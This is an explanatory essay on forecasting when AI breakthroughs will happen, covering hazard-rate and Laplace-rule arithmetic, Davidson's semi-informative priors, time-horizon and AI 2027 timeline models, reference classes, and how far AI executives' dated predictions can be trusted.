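# Forecasting when AI breakthroughs will happen, and whether AI executives' timelines can be trusted

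## What is a discrete breakthrough, and what makes a prediction of one testable?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do particular things. Much of it consists of extending past trends. For example, someone with three years of scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) can extend the curve another year and have a fair chance of being close. This doesn't work for predicting when a particular unsolved problem will be solved, because there are no partial scores to extend. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on his list of problems for the new century. He predicted a solution within a few years, according to the Mathematical Association of America, but it came in November 2026.

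A *discrete breakthrough* is a research advance that either has or has not happened by a given date, such as the proof of a named conjecture or a new training method that works. A *trend forecast* extends a measured quantity along its past path. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation predicts the rate of progress well on tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but poorly on tasks it cannot do at all. He cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster using it had no trend to extend for them. Breakthroughs also change existing trends. Erdil's example is the jump in mathematics scores after developers began letting models use more computation on each answer.

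### Where the edges of an event are

Proving a conjecture is about as clear-cut as research events get, and Thomas Kuhn gives a reason why in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. He argued that most discoveries have no exact date, because discovering something means recognising both that it is there and what it is, and the second part takes time. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas, but he still held beliefs about it that chemists later dropped. Kuhn would say only that oxygen was discovered no earlier than 1774, and by 1777 or shortly after. He placed the discovery of X-rays between 8 November and 28 December 1895. He allowed one exception, for cases where the concepts are ready in advance. Conjectures fit it well,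 since mathematicians can know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish before anyone has found one.

For some mathematical problems, it is harder to say whether they have been solved. One classification of Hilbert's 23 problems on MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, lists seven whose solutions are only partly accepted and three that are too vague ever to be called solved.

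A new training method is closer to oxygen, because its discovery could be dated in several ways. The date could be that of the first experiment inside a laboratory that beat the old method, the publication, the first replication by outsiders, or the first demonstration that the method still works on a very large model. Those dates may be a year or more apart, and the earliest may stay secret. Whether a method works is also a matter of degree. A method that saves 5 percent of the computation works, but few people would call it a breakthrough. A forecaster can avoid these problems by writing down a threshold beforehand, such as an outside group publishing a replication by the end of 2028 in which the method reaches the old score with a tenth of the computation. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but everyone can check whether the result met it.

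Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed threshold for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. Other writers mean AI that can automate nearly all AI research, or AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet one of these definitions long before it meets another, because economic effects can lag behind adoption. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116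 for the full automation of labour.

One of the eight definitions comes with a scale built on psychologists' tests of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The scale makes it possible to track progress toward AGI, but somebody still has to choose the score that counts as reaching it. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why his timeline was so short, his answer began "it really depends what you mean by timeline", according to The Singju Post's transcript. That is the right place to start, because any date for AGI is incomplete until the speaker says which definition they are using.

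### What a forecast has to contain

A usable forecast states an event, a date, a probability and *resolution criteria*, the written rule for later judging the forecast true or false, including who will judge it. Forecasters most often leave out the probability and the criteria. Without a probability, listeners can't tell a near-certainty from a hunch, and the forecaster can only be scored as right or wrong. If the criteria are missing, people start arguing about what the forecast meant when it comes due, and by then they know which reading suits them.

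The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, has a rule of this kind. Its prize rules (2022) allow an award only if a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians. "General acceptance" is vague, but the rule is workable because the institute has sole discretion to decide whether a solution has won it.

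The choice of rule can shift the date by years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified it the next day. A forecast of "proved by the end of 2026" is therefore true if a Lean certificate settles it but false if a Clay prize does, because the prize's two-year wait alone rules the date out. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (Hindustan Times) points out that a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem.

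### Ninety percent of which code?

A forecast can include a number and a date and still lack a rule for deciding whether it came true. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. He did not specify which code the 90 percent referred to.

Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90 percent of all the code produced, by anyone. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, chose what it considered a charitable reading, Anthropic's own code, and went looking for the figure about seven months later. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives several answers:

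- Of the lines that staff merged into shared code, averaged over the whole company, AI wrote something like 50 percent.
- On a minority of teams, the share of merged lines was around 90 percent.
- Counting all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone ran once and threw away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though hard to measure.

These are an outsider's estimates, based on public remarks and conversations with employees. If they are roughly right, the prediction failed on the first count and passed on the second, in the same month at the same company, and could pass or fail on the third. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a March 2026 post on the blog Daring Fireball, returned to the quotation after a year. The blog had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but the post conceded that 90 percent might well be right for lines of code.

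A precise metric can also measure the wrong thing. Redwood Research guesses that engineers whose AI tools write 90 percent of their code get less than twice as much done, because the tools make it easy to produce code of little value. Counting merged lines would show whether the prediction came true, but not how much of the programmers' work AI had taken over, which is what most listeners wanted to know.

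### Reading a median

Amodei gave a range but no probability, so Redwood Research had to supply one to score his prediction. It assumed that his median was four and a half months, which it translated into about a 65 percent chance of success within six months.

The *median* of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance of having happened. It is not a deadline, and it need not be the likeliest year. Even a forecaster with perfect judgement should expect half of all events to happen after their medians, so one missed date is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If five unrelated forecasts are sound, the chance that all five events happen after their medians is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. The chance is higher when one person makes all five forecasts about one technology, because a single mistaken belief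 about how fast AI improves can make all five wrong.

A median also doesn't show the spread around it. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question called *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which replaces the vague term AGI with a list of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. (Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrowing makes the dates on these sites earlier, since a narrow target is easier to hit.) In October 2025 the median was June 2033. The middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045, with a quarter before that window and a quarter after it. Someone who held this view could truthfully say "possibly by 2028", "around 2033" or "quite possibly not before 2045", even though these sound like three conflicting forecasts. When a company leader says that something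 could come "as early as" a certain year, that year is from the early end of the distribution, and listeners who mistake it for the middle will expect the event too soon.

### Forecasts, targets and aspirations

Business textbooks warn against confusing forecasts with goals. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and goals as what one would like to have happen. Planning brings the two together. In an AI company, a *target* is a date the company aims for. Managers may sensibly set it earlier than they expect to finish, because a tight deadline concentrates effort. A research director who sets a target of March and privately gives it a 30 percent chance has said nothing false, as long as nobody presents March as the forecast. An *aspiration* is something the company would like to bring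 about, often with no plan or date.

The difference often depends on a verb, which can change when someone repeats the prediction. Amodei's next sentence at the Council was that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The caption under his photograph in Fortune changed this possibility into a prediction that AI *will* be doing so by the same time next year. His original statement was hard to test, because "may" gives no probability and almost nothing that happened in those twelve months could have shown it to be wrong.

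### Error, optimism and overstatement

If a leader makes a proper forecast and the date passes without the event, there are at least three possible explanations, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The leader may have weighed the evidence fairly and been unlucky or mistaken (*honest error*). The leader may have believed the date because of a habit of expecting a better future, or faster progress, than the evidence warrants (*sincere optimism*). Or the leader may have named an earlier date than he or she believed (*overstatement*). Only overstatement and its opposite, *understatement*, which is naming a later date than one believes, are dishonest.

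Researchers have studied this problem in construction for decades, because railways and bridges so regularly cost more than their builders promised. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) argue in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that sincere optimism is not lying, since the forecaster is deceived too. They class "optimism" calculated from incentives as deliberate deception. To tell the two apart, they reason that a profession that was merely too hopeful would learn from its overruns and its estimates would improve. They saw no such learning in their data, so they rejected optimism as the main cause of the underestimates.

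That argument applies to AI only in part, because it depends on feedback. Bridge planners can compare their estimates with the final cost once the bridge is finished, but most long-range AI forecasts have not yet reached their dates. Sarma and colleagues count this shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A leader who predicts AGI too early may not have had the chance to learn from the mistake. In the later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2022) proposes that bias in small projects comes mostly from honest habits of mind, while bias in big, high-stakes projects comes mostly from deliberate misrepresentation, with some honest bias mixed in. Frontier AI is plainly a big, high-stakes project, but a proposition about projects in general cannot settle what any one person believed when naming a date. A motive to overstate is compatible with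 all three explanations.

The leaders of AI companies are an awkward source because they see systems that nobody outside has seen, and they profit from what listeners believe about those systems. Both were true in November 2026. Alpöge had used an internal version of Claude, so colleagues who followed his work were better placed to date the proof than any forecaster outside the company. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* records that he published it one day after Anthropic's stock market flotation. The flotation raised $81 billion, and Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge had messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce the proof. The proof was correct, but when a speaker has an interest in being believed, it is harder for everyone else to know how much weight to give even a true statement.

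The first question is how well anyone, inside or outside a company, can predict the date of a single research advance. The second is how much the people who know most about unreleased work let their interests affect the dates they predict.

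## How can a date be forecast for something that has never happened?

An event that has never happened, such as the proof of an unproved theorem, has no past occurrences to count. A forecaster still knows how long people have been trying, and may have a view on how hard such problems usually are. Sometimes there is also a measured trend in the right direction. Turning this information into a date requires an assumption, and working through the arithmetic shows how much the date depends on it.

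### A constant rate

The simplest assumption is that the event is equally likely in every year until it happens. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance per year that it happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. To get the chance over a longer period, cut t years into k short intervals. The event misses each interval with probability 1 − λt/k, so it misses all of them with probability (1 − λt/k)^k, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals shrink. Therefore:

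P(event within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.2, the chance is 18 percent within one year, 63 percent within five and 86 percent within ten. The median wait is about three and a half years, but the average is five because a few very long waits pull it up. So "more likely than not within four years" and "five years away on average" can describe the same belief.

In a process like this, past failures don't change the chance of success in the next year. If a forecaster is certain that the rate is 0.2, the median is still three and a half years away after ten years of failure. A forecaster who keeps saying that a technology is a few years off therefore isn't necessarily being inconsistent. But the forecaster shouldn't be certain, because nobody knows the rate for an unsolved problem. A long run of failures is more likely if the rate is low, so failure should lower the estimate of the rate.

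### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out by how much. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and suppose that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Multiplying by n + 1 makes the total come to 1. The chance of m more failures is the average of (1 − p)^m under these new weights:

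P(no success in the next m years) = ∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had worked for 70 years without building AGI. The chance of ten more years without it is 71/81, so the chance of success in that time is about 12 percent. Another forecaster might start the count in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, because they think earlier methods could never have succeeded. After 14 failed years, the chance of ten more is 15/25, so the chance of success is 40 percent.

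These two forecasters agree on every fact about AI and differ only on which year to start counting from. Setting the formula equal to one half gives m = n + 1, so under Laplace's rule the median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent, and the choice of starting year determines the forecast.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much the rule's forecast can depend on the starting year. At the start of 2026 the hypothesis had gone about 166 years without a proof, so the rule gave a chance of 1 in 168, or 0.6 percent, for that year. A forecaster who saw language models as a new kind of mathematician, and so counted only from 2023, would have counted three years without a proof and forecast a chance of 1 in 5. The proof came in November. One success can't show that 2023 was the right starting year, but failures by people working without AI were weak evidence about people working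 with it.

### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but Davidson argued against using it. Had the scientists at Dartmouth used the rule, they would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a method that starts with such a high probability still gives one that is too high after 64 failures. The result also depends on how long a trial lasts, since the ten-year probability falls to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials.

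Davidson's correction is to replace the 50 percent with a *first-trial probability*, 1/N, chosen by judgement. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(N + n/v). The number v, which he calls virtual successes, sets how stubbornly the forecaster holds on to the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by a research group that studies AI trends, gives an example with a first estimate of 1 in 100. After 100 failures the estimate falls to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly used 1, which gives

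P(no success in the next m trials) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

and this is Laplace's rule when N = 2. His preferred N was 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000. He got there by comparing AGI with several kinds of past project, and the choice of those past cases is a problem in itself. With N = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the formula gives 4 percent by 2036.

The two forecasters who disagreed about the starting year now nearly agree, because N, at 300, is much larger than either's count of failed years. The one who counts 70 failed years gets a 2.6 percent chance of success in the next ten years, and the one who counts 14 gets 3.1 percent. The disagreement is now about N. A first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 gives about a 1 percent chance of success by 2036, and 1 in 100 gives 9 percent. Epoch AI notes that the framework depends very heavily on N, which forecasters choose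 by subjectively selecting comparisons.

Davidson also changed what counts as a trial. A calendar year in which a thousand people work on a problem is hardly the same attempt as a year in which ten do. He therefore ran the calculation with a trial defined as a 1 percent rise in the total research effort so far, and again with a 1 percent rise in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow fast, which packs more trials into each coming year and raises the probability:

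| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

His overall estimate weighted each row equally and assigned a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

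Davidson offered these numbers in 2021 as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. The method leaves out how close AI has come to AGI and how fast it is approaching, which he listed among its weaknesses. Anyone who accepted 8 percent in 2021 should have revised it many times since. His estimate of how much past failure should lower the odds has held up better. Under his central assumptions, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the fact that nobody has built AGI yet is not enough reason to think it very unlikely soon.

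A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because there is no clear-cut first trial. Indeed, nobody in 1956 made an attempt that might have produced AGI within months. Davidson defends the trials as a way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will need, which can be reasonable even if research doesn't proceed by independent attempts. That answers the objection about trials, but the resulting probability still depends on his judgement. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior ought to work for mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Anyone who thinks those are much less likely than AGI needs a reason, and it will probably be recent progress in AI, which the method excludes.

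Davidson's framework doesn't set an amount of effort by which success becomes nearly certain. Erdil sets one in a similar calculation, taking evolution as proof that a search can find an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations, and that humanity has used 10^26 to 10^30 so far. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between humanity's total and that ceiling. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20 percent chance of success by then. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the ceiling, since lowering it to 10^36 would give 50 percent before halving.

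### When one breakthrough has to wait for another

Many forecasts are really about several advances. A company may need a training method that lets models keep learning after release, and only then can it find out what else is missing. If each advance has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and work on the second can't begin until the first is done, the chance of having both within t years is

P(both within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt)

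The first term inside the bracket covers the case in which neither breakthrough has happened, and the second covers the case in which only the first breakthrough has. The chance of one breakthrough within five years is 63 percent, compared with 26 percent for two in sequence and 8 percent for three. The median wait for two is 8.4 years, more than twice the median wait for one.

The forecast depends on whether one advance must come before the other, as well as on how many are needed. If teams could work on both advances from the start, the chance of having both within five years would be 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 percent. Saying that AGI needs "two more breakthroughs" is therefore not enough to forecast a date, even if everyone agrees on the rate. A list of missing breakthroughs is also likely to be too short, because some obstacles become visible only after researchers have cleared earlier ones.

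Davidson also tested models in which a series of steps must be completed in order, so the yearly chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, these models agreed with his simpler one to within a factor of two, because they didn't assume how many steps remained and by then there might be only one. Modeling a sequence therefore changes a forecast most when the field is young, or when the forecaster has good reason to think that particular steps are still missing.

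### Reading a date off a trend

A measured trend can also give a date for a discrete event, as long as the forecaster ties the event to a level of the measured quantity. The most widely used quantity of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If L₀ is today's horizon, L is the horizon at which the event should happen, and D is the time the horizon takes to double, then

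time until the event = D × log₂(L/L₀)

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and the event is expected when it reaches 32 hours, which is five doublings away. Those doublings would take 20 months at four months each, or 40 months at eight months each. That range of speeds is realistic. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described the new pace as tenfold a year, or one doubling about every three and a half months.

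Now suppose that 32 hours was a guess, and the true level could be anywhere from 8 hours to 128. Reaching it would then take three to seven doublings, or 12 to 56 months. Each end of that range requires errors in the same direction in both the level and the doubling time, so the ends deserve less weight than the middle. But the longest wait is now nearly five times the shortest, where before it was twice. There may also be no sufficient level, because the event needs something the tasks don't measure. A forecaster who gives that a 20 percent chance can't use the trend to justify a probability above 80 percent for the event by any date.

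Even the current level is hard to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On a random selection of the work inside AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizons for the easiest and hardest of these sets differ by five or six doublings, or roughly two to four years of progress at four to eight months per doubling.

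### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known threshold forecast is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which sets out the modelling behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do. The system must also work 30 times faster than that engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer using 5 percent of its computing power.

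Their first method was the calculation above with probability distributions in place of single numbers. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 years of human work, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was six weeks. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10 years of work is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which would take six years if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months.

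The model's dates were earlier largely because each forecaster also gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and the whole infinite series takes only 45 months. The horizon would then become infinite before the end of 2028, so the required level makes little difference. A horizon of 10 years of work would take 37 months to reach, and one of 1,200 years would take 41. The argument for such growth is that a person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, and the same may be true of AI. There were few data points to test this on.

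The second method extended scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks until they levelled off, probably in 2026, and then added the time AI would need to close a series of further gaps, such as learning to work in large codebases or without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Medians from professional forecasters at FutureSearch add up to about 75 months, and their figure for obstacles nobody had thought of was almost three times his. The model then shortened these times to allow for AI speeding up the research along the way.

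After also considering factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and the FutureSearch group's was 2033. In the model-based forecasts, 2027 was among the most likely single years, which is compatible with a median of 2030 when the distribution has a long tail of later years. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that the scenario's dates had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

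Since then the group has changed its dates several times, first later and then earlier. In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland moved the medians of his two models two years later. In December 2025 the group disclosed a bug in the code that adjusted for AI-assisted research. In the group's worked example, the code would have assumed that research ran at 3.06 times the normal speed instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months. The group replaced the model the same month, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying his own forecast was now "around 2030".

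The replacement still depended on the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the model and found that the one governing faster-than-exponential growth could by itself move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The alternative it offered has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check but doesn't supply the missing evidence about how the curve bends.

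The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *automated coder* had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a slightly easier milestone, reached when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the original scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

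In August the group stopped using the time horizon as its main measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because an automated coder should produce a large uplift almost by definition. In the simple version of the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was already 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

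The required level matters less than it did, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds under four months. The uncertainty now comes from the starting value. The AI Futures Project cites a METR experiment that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It also cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. The group also had estimates based on time horizons and on company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

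The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They now think a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

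They reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only those runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 and got a median of February 2027, though such runs were very unlikely under the model. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly explain why the August forecast had gone wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees more sharply. He argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that at 80 percent success OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He had little or no data from Anthropic,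 the one company METR's estimate covers, so his argument and METR's estimate could both be right about the companies they describe.

In about twenty months, the group moved its central dates back by a year or more and then forward by more than that. Revisions in both directions are what one would expect of people responding to evidence. The size of these shifts supports the width of the original ranges more than it supports any of the medians. The group also changed its milestone from superhuman coder to automated coder to superhuman AI researcher, so the successive dates don't all forecast the same event.

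### Why the rate doesn't stay constant

Several teams usually pursue an important result at the same time. If k teams work independently and each has a hazard rate of λ, the hazard rate for the first success is kλ. Five teams with a rate of 4 percent each therefore have the same combined rate as the single 20 percent process above. If they all try the same idea, however, their combined rate may be close to that of one team. So a forecaster needs to know how many different approaches people are trying, and can't learn this from a count of researchers.

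The number of teams and the computing power behind them have also been growing. For a rate that changes over time, the formula adds up the hazard year by year:

P(event within t years) = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

A constant rate of 0.05 a year gives a 22 percent chance of a breakthrough within five years and a 39 percent chance within ten. If the rate starts at 0.05 and doubles every two years, the chances are 49 and 99 percent. An observer in the first year would see almost no difference between the two cases. Rates can also fall, for example when researchers run out of promising ideas or funding.

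Secrecy makes failures harder to count, because outsiders see only what is published, and a breakthrough may have happened in a year when none was announced. Suppose companies hold back a breakthrough for two years. An outsider who has seen no breakthrough in 14 years then knows of only 12 failures, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/15, or 13 percent, that the breakthrough already exists. Unreleased work was clearly important at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR described came from unreleased internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

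Inspection from inside a company gives forecasters only limited help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A forecaster who relied on that report would have put too low a rate into even a good formula.

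With AI-assisted research, one advance can raise the rate of the next. In the earlier example of two breakthroughs in sequence, suppose the first doubles the rate for the second, from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of both within five years rises from 26 percent to 40. METR's figures suggest an effect of about this size, though for general progress rather than breakthroughs. The Indian Express quotes an estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to multiply a hazard rate directly by a productivity figure. Even the 1.9 describes improvement on well-specified tasks, and the chance of finding a new idea may not rise by the same factor.

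Companies can also slow down on purpose, as Amodei called on the industry to do in September 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its latest forecast, so if companies or governments impose one, a missed 2027 date would not show that the forecast was wrong. Estimating the most likely date therefore also requires a forecast of what companies and governments will do.

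## Which past cases give the right base rate?

Davidson chose his first-trial probability by comparing AGI with past projects, and many other forecasts of breakthroughs start the same way. The forecaster picks a set of past cases, the *reference class*, and calculates the *base rate*, which is how often such events have happened per year or per attempt. The arithmetic is easy, but several reference classes can look equally reasonable and still give very different rates.

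### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old violinist who smokes will live to 80. The insurer could use the survival rate for all 60-year-olds, for smokers or for musicians. The violinist belongs to all three groups, and their rates differ even though all three may be accurate. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Hans Reichenbach, who discussed it in 1949, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That rule doesn't always single out one class, because there may be good figures for smokers and for musicians but none for musicians who smoke.

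Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects all the main theories of probability, not just the theory that a probability is a frequency, as many philosophers had thought. Treating a probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid it. If nothing ties the belief to evidence about similar cases, it is unclear why anyone should be guided by it, and if something does, the forecaster again has to choose a class. Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a class. On this view, "the chance that this man reaches 80" has no definite value until someone adds a description of him, such as "a 60-year-old smoker". Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem of which value to act on.

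Forecasters of breakthroughs usually have too few past cases to test which facts about those cases improve their predictions. An insurer with thousands of customers can at least run that kind of test, but there are few famous conjectures and even fewer new training methods that changed the field.

### One conjecture, several rates

Imagine that in January 2025 someone named a famous unproved conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and asked for the chance of a proof by the end of 2026. One obvious class is other conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with the dates when people posed and resolved them. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. So whatever a conjecture's age, it has about an even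 chance of surviving another 117 years. The chance of a resolution within two years is

1 − 2^(−2/117) = 1.2 percent

The calculation includes conjectures that are still open. At each age, the method (a Kaplan–Meier estimate) compares the number of conjectures resolved at that age with the number that had survived until then, so an open conjecture counts as a survivor at every age it has reached so far. Leaving out the open conjectures would have made the half-life far too short.

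Another forecaster might count from the arrival of a new tool rather than from when the problem was posed. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. After seven years without a proof of the named conjecture, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of success in the next two years. Starting the count in 2023, with language models, gives 40 percent. Davidson's correction, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 20, would lower the 20 percent to 7 percent. The seven failures are weak evidence, since Quanta Magazine describes the early work as a niche area, and few of those years can have included a serious attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

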